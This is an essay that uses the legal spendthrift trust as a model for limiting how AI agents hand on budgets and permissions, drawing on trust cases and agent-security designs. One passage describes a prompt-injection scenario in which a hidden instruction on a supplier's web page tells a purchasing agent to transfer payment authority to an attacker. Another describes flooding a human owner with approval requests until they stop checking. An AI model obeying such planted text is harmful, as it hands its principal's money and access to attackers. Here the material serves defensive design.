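# Spendthrift trusts as a model for limiting what AI agents can delegate or transfer

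## How spendthrift trusts work and what an AI agent can hand on

A spendthrift trust is a legal arrangement for giving someone money over time. Until a payment arrives, the recipient cannot sell or pledge it, and the recipient's creditors cannot take it. The name comes from the typical case, a relative who squanders money. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, accounts or other software. People who deploy one often give it money to spend and permission to act, and they worry that it can pass some of this on to other agents, sometimes with no human watching. A rule modelled on the spendthrift trust might limit such transfers, depending on how the trust rule works in detail and what an agent has to hand on.

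### The trust and its three parties

A trust splits the ownership of property between a trustee and a beneficiary. The settlor sets up the trust, puts property into it and writes its terms. The trustee holds and manages the property for the beneficiary, whose right to benefit from it is called the beneficial interest.

Suppose a grandmother puts $300,000 into trust with a bank and instructs the bank to pay her grandson $1,000 a month. She is the settlor, the bank is the trustee and the grandson is the beneficiary. The bank has legal title to the $300,000 but may not spend it on itself, and if the bank becomes insolvent, its own creditors have no claim on the money. The grandson cannot withdraw the $300,000, but he has a claim on the bank for $1,000 each month.

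One person can be both trustee and beneficiary. In Morrison v. Doyle, a Minnesota case reprinted by CALI, a publisher of legal teaching materials, William Doyle was the trustee and main beneficiary of a trust that his wife had set up. Business creditors held a judgment of about $56,000 against him. The lower courts let them reach the trust, partly because they thought his interests as trustee and beneficiary had merged. The state's supreme court reversed, treating the two interests as separate, and the creditors got nothing from the trust.

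The grandson's claim on the bank is property. Normally, he could sell it, give it away or use it as security for a loan, and a court could order the bank to pay his creditors out of it. A spendthrift clause prevents all of this.

### What section 502 requires

Trust law in the United States is mostly state law. The Uniform Trust Code is a model statute from 2000 that states can enact with or without changes. Its reporter, the scholar responsible for the drafting, recalls in the ACTEC Foundation's *The Uniform Trust Code Turns 25* that the main aim was to codify the common law, the rules judges had already worked out case by case. The rule on spendthrift clauses is section 502, in the fifth article, *Creditor's Claims; Spendthrift and Discretionary Trusts*. The drafters added an official comment to each section.

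Under section 502(a), a spendthrift clause is valid only if it restrains "both voluntary and involuntary transfer" of what the beneficiary holds. A voluntary transfer is one the holder chooses to make, such as a sale, gift, pledge or assignment (signing a right over to someone else). An involuntary transfer is a taking without the holder's choice, usually by a creditor. According to the drafters' comment, a settlor therefore cannot let the grandson sell his payments while shutting out his creditors, or forbid him to sell them while letting his creditors collect.

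Under section 502(b), the settlor need only write that the beneficiary holds the interest subject to a "spendthrift trust", or something similar. Lawyers tend to write more. In a sample clause from CALI, the beneficiary is "restrained from alienating, anticipating, encumbering, or in any manner assigning" the interest, and the second half of the clause protects the interest from legal process, bankruptcy and creditors' claims.

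Under Section 502(c), the beneficiary may not transfer the interest in violation of the clause. With some exceptions, neither a creditor nor a person who has taken an assignment may reach the interest, or a payment by the trustee, "before its receipt by the beneficiary". The protection therefore stops once the beneficiary receives the payment, and much of the example below depends on that limit.

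The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 502. Spendthrift provision* adopts all this almost word for word. New York has the opposite default. The New York State Senate's *§ 7-1.5 When trust interest inalienable; exception* bars a beneficiary from transferring a right to trust income unless the trust document grants a power to do so.

Lawyers call this type of restriction a disabling restraint because an attempted transfer has no binding effect and the holder keeps the interest. Under a forfeiture restraint, the grandson would lose his interest just by trying to sell it.

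A beneficiary can still refuse an interest covered by a spendthrift clause, because refusing an interest is different from transferring one already owned. But the clause can also block dealings that look harmless. Greenleaf Trust's *Spendthrift Clauses* (2024) gives the example of a beneficiary who wants to borrow from the trust itself, where the clause might stop the trustee from lending because the trustee would have no collateral.

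### Selling twelve payments for $9,000

Suppose the grandson wants cash. A buyer offers him $9,000 today for the next twelve payments, which total $12,000. If the first payment is due in a month, accepting the offer is equivalent to borrowing at about 4.7 percent a month. He signs an assignment and takes the money.

Without a spendthrift clause, the buyer could enforce the assignment against the bank. Section 501 of the code lets a court order the trustee to pay a creditor or an assignee out of present and future distributions, so one order could cover the whole year.

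With the clause, the buyer cannot make the bank pay anything. But according to the official comment to section 502 in *Creditor's Claims; Spendthrift and Discretionary Trusts*, a trustee "may choose to honor" the purported assignment. The bank can treat the grandson's signature as an instruction about where to send his money, and can go back to paying him whenever it likes. The grandson can also withdraw the instruction, but only for future payments. If the bank pays the buyer for three months and the grandson then changes his mind, the buyer keeps the $3,000, the other nine payments go to the grandson, and the bank does not have to pay him the first three again.

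Lizzie Bartholomew, a Pennsylvania woman with income from her grandfather's trust, tested that last point. She assigned part of the income in 1908 to secure a $4,000 loan and signed over the rest in 1909. The trustee paid the lender and the buyers for some 28 years. When the trust ended, she argued that her assignments had never been valid and that the trustee owed her the whole sum. In *Keeler's Estate* (1938), Justice Stern, writing for the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, rejected her claim, first because her grandfather's will did not expressly ban transfer, which made it a looser kind of trust. He added that she would also have lost under a true spendthrift clause, because an assignment under such a clause works as a revocable order to the trustee, and the person paid keeps whatever arrived before the revocation. If she had revoked the assignments and the trustee had kept paying the buyers,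 the trustee would have owed her those later payments.

Next, a lender sues the grandson over a $5,000 debt and wins. The lender can enforce the judgment against the grandson's car or savings, but has to wait for money to leave the trust before collecting it. Only a few favoured classes of creditor, such as a child with a support order, can enforce a judgment against the bank. The bank cannot make other creditors wait indefinitely, because section 506 lets a creditor reach a fixed payment that the trustee has failed to make within a reasonable time after its due date. The drafters describe this as a compromise. A trustee should not be able to defeat creditors by withholding money it has to pay, but the clause would protect almost nothing if creditors could seize each payment on the day it fell due.

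On the first of the month, the bank pays the grandson $1,000, and the trust no longer protects that money. He can spend it, give it to a friend or pass it to the buyer, and the lender can have it seized. Seawell (1938), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Kelly v. Kelly*, called this "everywhere agreed". The payments the bank still holds stay protected, so the lender must wait until they are paid out.

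Courts disagree about only one part of the example, the buyer's position at this stage. In the Kelly case, a husband had assigned his wife half of whatever he might receive from a trust. A Pennsylvania court refused to make the trustee pay her, and the money later reached the husband. Seawell held that she neither owned that money nor had a lien on it, because the settlor had wanted it to reach him free of such charges. But the failed assignment still counted as a promise to pay, so she could sue him for breaking it and collect damages from his property, including the money from the trust. On that view, the grandson's buyer can claim the value of the nine missing payments and collect from each $1,000 after the grandson receives it.

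A New York judge took a more guarded view in *In re the Estate of Vought* (Di Falco, 1972). Chance Vought Jr. had signed away $450,000 of a future inheritance, reportedly for $78,750, or 17.5 cents on the dollar. Earlier rulings had made the assignments void against the trustee. Di Falco let the buyers' claims for breach of promise and for their money back go to trial, but held that courts should not enforce such a promise if the price was inadequate and the bargaining power grossly unequal. He also discussed a Missouri decision that refused to enforce any promise of this kind, on the ground that it was in effect an assignment.

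A spendthrift clause is very effective at preventing a trustee from being forced to pay a stranger, but it is less effective against the beneficiary's own promises, and how much less depends on the state.

### A task, a budget and a permission

An agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, known in law as the principal. A company's purchasing agent, for instance, might hand part of its work to other agents, called sub-agents. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing up the work. They also note that an AI agent can delegate to a human.

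An agent can hand on a task, a budget or a permission. A task is a piece of work, such as comparing the prices of three suppliers. A budget is a limit on the money, computing time or other countable resource that the agent may use. A permission is authorization to do a certain kind of thing, such as reading the company's supplier database. Many systems combine a permission and a budget in a grant, which also records the permission's scope and expiry date.

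Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, pull these apart formally. They describe an agent's job as a list of seven items:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

I is what the agent receives and O is what it must deliver, and together they make up the task. S is the set of skills and tools the agent may use, so it includes permissions. An agent engaged for data analysis may not call a payment service, even if it technically could. R is the budget, for example 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), 50 calls to outside services and $5 in outside costs. T is the time limit, Φ sets the conditions for success and Ψ sets the conditions for stopping. I and R need to be separate because a short question can lead to long and expensive reasoning. Ye and Tan open with a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system with no set budget kept asking each other for clarification,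 in a loop that ran for eleven days and cost $47,000.

The three things can be handed on separately. A purchasing agent can ask a sub-agent to summarise a document pasted into the request, which requires no database access and perhaps a few cents of computing time. It can also hand over database access along with the task. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose, an agent that hands on a task remains responsible for it. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C botches the work, A holds B accountable and B must hold C accountable.

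Budgets and permissions behave quite differently when an agent shares them. Take a purchasing agent that may spend $500, an example from Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. If it gives a sub-agent $200 of that, it has $300 left. Ye and Tan state the general rule as an inequality, in which the budgets of the sub-agents must add up to no more than the budget of the agent that created them:

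ΣRᵢ ≤ R(parent)

Whatever a sub-agent doesn't spend can return to the pool. But if the same purchasing agent has permission to read the supplier database and lets four sub-agents read it too, five agents have the permission and the purchasing agent keeps its own access. As Zhu and Wang put it, two sub-agents can hold the same scope, but only one of them may use up the last unit of a budget.

Software that treats a budget like a permission and copies the number to each sub-agent lets them spend the same money several times. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026, across 21 software frameworks for building agents. The cases come from public bug reports, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is. In eleven of them, an agent splits work among several sub-agents that draw on one budget at the same time.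 When Khan reproduced this pattern, ordinary concurrent code broke the spending limit in all 30 runs. Three more careful versions never did, including one that used only a shared counter with a proper lock. Khan proposes making the budget a value that a program can move but not copy, so that code which spends a budget after handing it on will not compile. A good programmer can get the same result with a lock, but the compiler check also protects against careless programming.

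A budget can be exceeded even when it is divided correctly. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a coordinating agent may make two payments and allots one each to sub-agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The control software later marks A as failed and returns its unit to the pool, B spends that unit, and then A's original payment goes through. That makes three payments on a budget of two, although every step looked reasonable at the time. Zhu and Wang propose keeping A's unit charged until there is proof of what happened to the payment, however long that takes.

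A beneficial interest is like a budget because whoever transfers it gives it up. If the grandson could sell his twelve payments, he would no longer have them and could not validly sell them again. An agent that passes on a permission still has it, just as a person who shares a door code still knows the code, so in trust law terms the agent has transferred nothing. A spendthrift rule for agents would therefore have to forbid copying as well as transfer. Section 502 gives no guidance on copying because a right to $1,000 a month cannot be copied.

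### Matching the parts

The settlor has the clearest counterpart, which is the agent's human owner. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a way to give agents verifiable identities, in which the owner issues each grant as a signed credential. The credential names one agent and expires at a set time, and the owner can revoke it sooner. The owner sets the terms much as the grandmother did.

The best candidate for the trustee's role is an enforcement point, software outside the AI model that checks each action against the grant and blocks any that exceed it. In Zhu and Wang's design, the agent can propose a payment but cannot create or refund budget. Trusted software keeps the accounts, and a gateway checks every payment before it goes out. Much like the grandson with the $300,000, the agent has a claim on its budget but does not hold the money. Unlike a bank, which exercises judgement and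 owes the grandson duties that a court will enforce, the gateway only applies rules, and any duties belong to the company that runs it.

The beneficiary is harder to match to an AI agent. The Maine Legislature's *§103. Definitions*, part of that state's version of the code, defines a beneficiary as "a person" with a beneficial interest, and an agent normally spends money for its principal's benefit anyway. The ban on involuntary transfer also has only a loose counterpart, because agents seldom have creditors. Outsiders who try to get at an agent's grants are more often attackers, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that an attacker can trick an agent with valid credentials into misusing them. The reasons for shutting out creditors and attackers differ, because a lender with a court judgment has a lawful claim and an attacker does not.

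Finally, receipt has two possible counterparts. One is money arriving in an account that only the agent controls. The other is information the agent has read. Once an agent has read the supplier database, it can repeat the contents to anyone it can reach, even if its grant forbids it to pass on the permission to read it.

| Part of the trust | Nearest counterpart in an agent system | Match |
|---|---|---|
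| Settlor | The person or company that sets up the agent and issues its grants | Good |
| Trust property | The money, computing time and accounts on which the grants draw | Good |
| Trustee | The enforcement point, with the company that runs it | **Doubtful.** The software has no judgement and owes no duties |
| Beneficiary | The AI agent | **Doubtful.** The Maine Legislature requires "a person", and the agent spends for its principal |
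| Beneficial interest | The grant | Good for a budget. **Doubtful** for a permission, which its holder keeps after copying it |
| Ban on voluntary transfer | A delegation depth of zero (the agent may pass the grant on zero times) | Good, if the ban also covers copying |
| Ban on involuntary transfer | Protection of the grant against outsiders | **Doubtful.** A creditor has a lawful claim and an attacker has none |
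| Purported assignment that the trustee honours | A sub-agent's use of the agent's budget, at the agent's request and with the operator's consent, which either can end | Good for a budget |
| Receipt of a payment | Money in an account that the agent alone controls, or information it has read | **Doubtful.** The money usually still belongs to the principal, and no creditor is waiting for the information |
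| None: a beneficiary has no work to do | The task | No match |

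## The case for authority an agent cannot pass on

The strictest way to apply a spendthrift clause to AI agents is to set the delegation depth of every grant to zero. An agent could then spend its budget and use its permissions itself, but an attempt to give either to another agent would have no effect. No author appears to have proposed the spendthrift clause by name as a model for AI agents, so anyone making the case has to draw on trust law and the designs of agent systems.

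A few writers come close to this idea. Crawford's *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (2026) applies trust law to AI, but its subject is trusts that pay for the upkeep of AI companions. Digital Bytes' *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability* draws on Roman law to argue that an agent needs a budget and a clear mandate but not legal personhood.

### How American courts came to allow the clause

English law rejected the disabling restraint in Brandon v. Robinson (1811). Lord Eldon held that someone who gives property to a man for life "cannot take away the incidents of a life-estate", which include the power to sell the estate and liability for the owner's debts. English settlors who worried about a careless heir had to use a forfeiture restraint instead.

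American law took another path, partly by accident. Getzler (2009), in *Transplantation and Mutation in Anglo-American Trust Law*, traces the spendthrift trust to two states. New York's reformers of 1828 wanted to strengthen creditors and allowed inalienable trusts only for people they thought vulnerable, such as married women and children, but an 1830 revision opened these trusts to everyone. Pennsylvania originally had no court of equity, the type of court that enforced trusts, so creditors had no good way to reach a beneficiary's interest. Early American judges sometimes mistook such gaps for a feature of the property itself. Getzler points out that American property law ended up more dynastic than that of aristocratic England, even though America was a republic.

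The usual justification of the clause comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nichols, Assignee, v. Eaton et al* (1875). Sarah Eaton had left her children the income from a trust. Under her will, a son who went bankrupt lost his right to the income. It went to his wife and children or, if he had none, stayed in the trust, but the trustees could still choose to pay him. Her son Amasa, who was unmarried, failed in business in 1867 and became bankrupt the next year. He was also one of the three trustees, and his creditors' representative complained that he had since received $25,000 from the fund. The creditors lost because bankruptcy had ended Amasa's right to the income, and they could not seize the possibility that the trustees might choose to pay him.

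That was enough to decide the case under English rules, but Justice Miller went on to reject those rules. He saw no reason why someone who gives property away and gets nothing back should not set the terms of the gift. He added that a parent may want to shield a child from "the vicissitudes of fortune, and even his own improvidence, or incapacity for self-protection".

In *Spendthrift Trusts and Public Policy*, Hirsch (1995) is unimpressed by the doctrine's legal origins. Miller's remarks were not needed for the decision, and the lawyers had not argued the point. Miller also relied on Pennsylvania cases, apparently without noticing that state's odd procedure. Several influential treatises happened to be coming out in new editions, which cited the case, and later courts then cited the treatises. By 1995 only New Hampshire and North Carolina still refused to enforce spendthrift trusts. This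 history doesn't show that the clause is a bad idea, but it makes the clause's wide acceptance weak evidence that it is a good one.

The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts made a more careful argument in *Broadway National Bank v. Adams* (1882). A man had left $75,000 in trust to pay his brother Charles an income twice a year, free from the control of Charles's creditors, and a bank that Charles owed money tried to collect from the trust. The bank could point to an old rule that nobody may transfer property outright and also forbid the new owner to sell it. Chief Justice Morton replied that the trust did not prevent any property from being sold, because the trustee could sell the investments at any time and Charles owned each payment outright once he received it. Morton also asked why someone creating a trust should have to use a forfeiture clause to get a result he could write into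 the trust directly. The same court later quoted that passage in *Boston Safe Deposit & Trust Co. v. Collier*.

### Whose gift, and whose protection

The argument that a giver may set the terms is stronger for an agent than for an heir. Eldon objected to a donor giving property away and still controlling what the recipient does with it. A company that lets a purchasing agent spend $500 still owns the money, so it restricts no one's property rights by allowing only that agent to spend it. The restriction is harder to justify to outsiders. Miller thought lenders had no grounds for complaint because wills were public records they could read, but the terms of an agent's grant are usually private.

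The protective argument is harder to apply to AI agents. Miller wanted to save the heir from poverty, but an agent is no worse off when its budget is gone, leaving aside whether AI systems can have interests of their own. The principal is the one who needs protection. This weakens the argument in one respect, because the principal can decide how much protection it wants. A company can drop a ban on delegation that it finds too expensive, whereas an heir cannot cancel the clause in his trust. The protective argument therefore gives companies a reason to adopt a ban, but gives lawmakers little reason to impose one unless an agent's mistakes also hurt other people.

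The picture of a holder who is easily talked into a bad bargain does carry over to AI agents. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) compares delegation to software with delegation to colleagues. Manipulating a colleague takes social engineering, which organisations recognise as an attack and train their staff to resist. But anyone who can influence what an agent reads can steer it, such as by planting instructions in a document it retrieves. People also tend to say when a task is beyond them, but AI systems sound about equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for what they say, so an agent under pressure may give little warning.

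Suppose a purchasing agent opens a supplier's web page on which an attacker has hidden an instruction to transfer payment authority to a "checkout assistant". An agent that can delegate may give the attacker's software separate payment authority, which the software can use until someone notices. If delegation is banned, the attacker has to keep fooling the same agent, and every payment still goes through that agent's checks. The ban doesn't stop the agent from making a bad payment itself or acting for the attacker in other ways, so it does little against an attacker who wants only one payment and helps most against one who wants lasting access.

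### A rule for a holder nobody can sue

Most bans on delegation are promises backed by consequences. Employees agree not to share their passwords, and mostly comply because they could lose their jobs. A builder who subcontracts in breach of contract can expect a lawsuit. Such bans therefore need a holder who has something to lose, cares about losing it, and can be found.

A disabling restraint works even if the grandson is broke, reckless and indifferent to court orders, because the buyer still can't make the bank pay. A buyer who knows this has little reason to offer him $9,000, so the clause reduces temptation without changing the grandson's character. The same should be true of agents. If a transferred grant is useless to whoever receives it, an attacker gains nothing by persuading an agent to transfer one.

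The best argument for applying spendthrift restraints to AI agents is that agents are very hard to deter. Dykstra observes that a colleague who approves a change can be questioned and punished, but an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless people have designed the surrounding system to assign responsibility. Suing the owner instead does not always work. Pearson notes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that the owner might die, live in a country that ordinary legal process does not reach, or be a shell company with no money. A chain of agents can also grow so long that nobody can connect what the last one did to the person who created the first. A ban on passing on authority addresses this last problem directly by preventing a chain of authority from forming.

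The argument doesn't deal with the shell company, though, which exposes a weakness in the trust comparison. The grandson's clause works because the bank has assets and a licence and obeys the courts. The clause removes the need to deter the grandson only because someone can still deter the bank. For an agent, the company running the enforcement point plays the bank's role. If this company is solvent and reachable, a threat of liability might have persuaded it to restrain its agents anyway. If it is a shell, it may not run an enforcement point. The argument is most persuasive when a responsible operator has to control an agent that penalties can't deter.

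A spendthrift clause bans both voluntary transfers and seizure by creditors, and both bans matter. Hirsch thinks banning only voluntary transfers would be pointless, because a beneficiary who wanted a lump sum could borrow against the income and let the lender seize it. He cites another scholar, Bogert, for the view that banning only seizure would also fail, since creditors would pressure the beneficiary until he handed the money over. Similarly, a rule that an agent may not give away its access key does little good if the agent can leave the key in a shared folder where another agent picks it up.

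### Blocking the attempt or ending the agent's authority

English courts still refuse to enforce disabling restraints, so settlors use a protective trust instead. The beneficiary receives a fixed income until he goes bankrupt or tries to sell it. His right then ends, and the trustees decide what, if anything, to pay him or his family. Sarah Eaton's will worked in much the same way. An agent system built on this model would revoke an agent's authority as soon as the agent tried to delegate it, and a human would decide what happened next.

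Morton treated the two restraints as different routes to the same result. The result is nearly the same for creditors, but not for the beneficiary. Charles Adams kept a right to his income, while Amasa Eaton lost his and depended on the trustees' goodwill. Hirsch notes that the restraints also lead to different conflicts between creditors and beneficiaries. Under a disabling restraint, creditors try to find each payment after it leaves the trust, while the beneficiary evades them by having the trustee pay into a different bank every month. Under a forfeiture restraint, a creditor threatens to seize the interest, which would destroy it for both of them, unless the beneficiary finds the money elsewhere.

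Forfeiture is a doubtful way to deter an agent. The agent would have to give weight to losing its grant and recognise that its action counted as a transfer, and an agent following planted instructions may not recognise this. Forfeiture makes more sense as a precaution. An agent that tries to give its budget to a stranger has probably been manipulated or is malfunctioning. Blocking only that attempt leaves the agent running with the rest of its authority, which an attacker could try to exploit in another way.

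However, automatic forfeiture lets anyone who can trick an agent into attempting a transfer shut it down, which may be all that a competitor or vandal wants. Honest mistakes would also do more harm. An agent that shares a file too widely while asking for help could lose its authority halfway through a batch of payments, and someone would have to work out which suppliers had been paid.

For most purposes the better design is probably to block every attempted transfer automatically and let a human decide whether to revoke the grant. But human discretion has its own bias. Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, explains why trustees with discretion tend to be stingy. If they pay too little, a court orders them to pay more, but if they pay too much, they owe the excess personally. Similarly, an employee who is blamed for every bad approval but never for a needless shutdown will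 probably shut down a lot of agents.

### Gray's anger and Hirsch's economics

John Chipman Gray, the Harvard law professor who wrote *Restraints on the Alienation of Property*, was the leading opponent of the spendthrift trust. He had once written that Nichols v. Eaton surprised him, but in the preface to his second edition of 1895 he wrote that "Surprise was an inadequate word" (excerpt reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's). His best-known complaint was that such trusts created a privileged class who could speculate, borrow and default while living comfortably on money no creditor could touch. He also thought it wrong for the law to protect grown men from their own folly.

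The objection that spendthrift trusts help people avoid their debts also applies to AI agents, since a company could let its agents run up bills against budgets that suppliers cannot collect from. The objection that these trusts treat adults as unable to run their own lives does not apply, because a rule for software takes away no adult's freedom.

Gray also objected that property ought to circulate. Economists would say that it should go to whoever can make the best use of it, and that a ban on sale hinders this. Hirsch replies, much as Morton did, that the trustee can still sell everything in the trust, so only the beneficiary's stream of income cannot be transferred. This reply fits agents well, because a company can take back an agent's unspent $300 whenever it likes and give it to a more useful agent.

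A ban on sale still loses some value. In an example from Sitkoff, the future income from a trust is worth $10 to the beneficiary but would be worth $15 to someone better at supervising trustees, so the ban wastes $5. The settlor presumably accepts this loss because she expects the beneficiary would otherwise sell for less than $10.

The same numbers help to show when a ban makes sense for an agent. Say an agent can get $10 worth of work out of its budget, while a specialist sub-agent could get $15 worth. If p is the chance that the agent picks a fraudulent or useless sub-agent and the whole budget is wasted, delegating is worth 15(1 − p) on average. The ban is better only if

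15(1 − p) < 10, or p > 1/3.

An agent that chose so badly would not be much use for anything else, so a complete ban looks hard to justify for small budgets and decent agents. Permissions are different, because the possible loss doesn't depend on the value of the task. If the same sub-agent also needs access to customer records, and a leak would cost $10,000, the ban is better once p exceeds about 0.05 percent. This suggests being much stricter about permissions than about small sums of money.

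Hirsch also examines the old argument that spendthrift trusts keep heirs off public support. People who know that the state will rescue them may take too many risks, and an income they can't sell limits how much they can lose. He accepts the argument but thinks it proves little, because rich heirs are unlikely to gamble away a fortune in the expectation of welfare, and because it only justifies protecting an income up to the level of basic support. A similar argument for agents would start from the harm to outsiders, such as customers whose records leak. A company that bears only part of this harm will take too little care. Similarly, this justifies a legally required ban only to the extent that other people bear the costs.

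The psychological side of the case applies less well to AI agents. Economists usually assume that beneficiaries plan sensibly, and Hirsch turns to cognitive psychology because some beneficiaries don't. People who tend to overspend irrationally may be better off with a monthly payment than with a lump sum. But impatience to spend doesn't explain why a purchasing agent transfers its budget to a fraudster. Research on how people save is little help in estimating how often an agent falls for planted instructions, so that evidence has to come from tests of agents.

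### A human signature for every sub-agent

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment system that comes fairly close to a spendthrift rule. The Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol (AESP) is open-source software for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, and its guiding principle is that agents should be "economically capable but never economically sovereign". The human owner holds a master key, from which the software derives a separate key for each agent. The owner also signs a certificate for each agent that lists what the agent may do, the largest payment it may make by itself and the date its authority expires.

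Under AESP, an agent cannot create a working sub-agent by itself, because the human must sign the sub-agent's certificate and spending policy. The sub-agent's powers must fall within those of its parent agent, its budget comes out of the parent's, and the hierarchy can be at most five levels deep by default. If the sub-agent needs an exception, the request goes to the human, because a parent agent may not approve it. AESP is looser than a delegation depth of zero because it allows teams, but the agent cannot decide to extend authority to anyone else. In trust terms, the grandson still can't sell his payments, but his grandmother has kept the power to add a cousin as a beneficiary.

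Payments work similarly. The software runs eight checks on each one, including its size, the time of day, the recipient and the remaining budget. If the payment satisfies the owner's policy, the software signs it. Otherwise the payment waits for the human. This is a disabling restraint, because the agent keeps the rest of its authority. The owner can also freeze an agent completely, but a freeze does not recall payments the software has already signed and released. Widening an agent's authority requires the owner's consent too, and a budget increase requires a fingerprint or face scan.

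Wang acknowledges two weaknesses in AESP. Its guarantees hold only if the agent has no direct access to the code that signs payments. An attacker could also flood the owner with requests, say 50 in half an hour, until the owner starts approving them without looking, and AESP does not limit the rate of requests or detect this kind of fatigue. The design aims to block at least 90 percent of unauthorised transactions while holding up at most 5 percent of legitimate ones. Wang presents these targets as hypotheses, with a plan for testing them, rather than as measured results.

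Requiring a human signature for every sub-agent takes a lot of human attention. Dykstra suggests a less demanding approach, listing in advance the decisions that no agent may make or pass on. People who can be held accountable should write the list and revise it as conditions change, and the agent should follow it but be unable to edit it. For example, a cyber-defence agent might isolate a suspicious computer briefly but need an operator's confirmation before permanently changing security policy. Software that looks for flaws in an insulin-delivery system would have no part in deciding whether to release an update to patients. Agents may still delegate other matters if a human can trace what was authorised at each step. This is like putting a spendthrift clause on part of a trust. It requires far fewer signatures, but people must identify the dangerous decisions before an agent faces them.

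### What a ban costs in lost work

Karp argues the opposite in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*. Programmers call a popular fix that tends to make things worse an anti-pattern, and Karp has argued for decades for systems that let people delegate safely. The most obvious drawback of a ban is losing the work that agents do better together, and experiments from 2025 give some idea of how large that loss is.

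In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared a single agent running Claude Opus 4 with a team in which Opus 4 directed several agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The team scored 90.2 percent higher on the company's internal research tests. When asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the search and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. But teams used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for single agents, so some of the gain probably came from using more tokens.

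*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) controlled for this by giving single agents and teams the same tools and comparable token budgets. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every type of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. Using a team also helped less, or did harm, once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. The models in both experiments are more than a year old, so the exact figures may no longer hold, but the difference between divisible and sequential work makes sense because agents save time by working on separate pieces and use much of their token budget updating each other when they share one chain of steps.

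A ban on delegation therefore does no harm on some tasks but could do a lot on others. Even when work can be divided among agents, most of the benefit of dividing it could remain, because an agent can assign a task without passing on authority. For example, a company could directly grant each of ten search agents a small budget and permission to read public web pages, then let a coordinating agent assign them work. The coordinator would transfer no authority, and the company would know exactly what authority each agent had.

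The ban does cause problems when the work needs a helper that nobody planned for. Suppose that at three in the morning the coordinator finds that an important contract is in Hungarian, and that the best translation agent belongs to another company and needs access to the contract archive. Under AESP, or any other rule that requires a human signature, the coordinator has to wake somebody up or leave the contract until morning.

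## The case for passing on only part of what an agent holds

Under most recent security designs, the coordinator could hire the translation agent at three in the morning without giving it the whole contract archive. The coordinator would issue a new grant that covers only reading the Hungarian contract, expires in half an hour and has a delegation depth of zero. Security engineers call this attenuation, the rule that a grant passed on may be narrower than the original but never wider. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) builds the rule into a general architecture for agent systems, and *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) does the same in an authorization framework from Huawei. AESP follows the rule but also requires the owner's signature.

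### Permission to give permission

In the framework that Tomašev and colleagues published in February 2026, an agent that delegates part of its task must give the sub-agent access to only the resources it needs. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent translating one contract would then get that contract rather than the whole archive. Permissions can also limit what a sub-agent does with a tool, for example by letting it read certain rows of a database but not change them. Agents can hold standing permissions for routine work that people can easily undo. In fields such as health care, access would last only as long as the immediate task and might need a human's approval.

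Tomašev and colleagues also suggest meta-permissions, which govern the permissions an agent may grant to others. Doing a task well and judging who else can do it are different skills. The coordinator may search an archive well and still not know which of forty translation agents is honest. A company could let it read the archive but not share that access, or require it to submit each proposed transfer to an outside verifier first. A total ban is the extreme case, in which an agent may not grant any permissions. A company can therefore set the delegation depth for each grant instead of choosing between a ban and attenuation for its whole system.

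The verifier still needs a way to tell an honest sub-agent from a fraud. Tomašev and colleagues propose public records of each agent's past work, but they note that an agent can inflate its record by taking only easy, low-risk jobs.

Common software standards support little of this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI models to tools and data, but Tomašev and colleagues complain that it gives a caller either full use of a tool or none. OAuth does let people give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password, but Ibrahim and Li argue that it works poorly for chains of agents. Each additional agent needs another nested token, and a token's contents can't change after it is issued, while an agent may come up with actions that nobody listed in advance.

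Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens that carry their own restrictions, modelled on a 2014 format called macaroons. Suppose an agent holds a token for a shared drive. Before passing it on, the agent adds restrictions that allow only reading, and only in the folder Project X. The next agent can add more restrictions but can't remove these, because each one changes the token's cryptographic signature in a way the new holder can't undo. However, the format doesn't force an agent to add restrictions, so a careless or manipulated agent can still pass on the token unchanged.

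### A proof that authority cannot grow

The definition below combines one by Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, with one by Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*. Write a grant as

g = (A, K, t, d)

where A is the set of actions it allows, K is the set of conditions that every action must meet, t is the expiry time and d is the delegation depth. A second grant g′ attenuates g if

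A′ ⊆ A, K′ ⊇ K, t′ ≤ t and d′ < d.

A sub-agent may take only actions its parent may take, and it must meet all of its parent's conditions. Its grant expires no later than its parent's, and its delegation depth is smaller. The parent can add conditions because each one narrows the grant. If the coordinator may read contracts only from the company's own network, the translation agent must meet that condition too. The coordinator can also require the translation agent to return the text only to the coordinator.

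Now take a chain of grants g₀, g₁, …, gₙ in which each one attenuates the one before. The claim is that the last grant never exceeds the first:

Aₙ ⊆ A₀, Kₙ ⊇ K₀, tₙ ≤ t₀ and dₙ ≤ d₀ − n.

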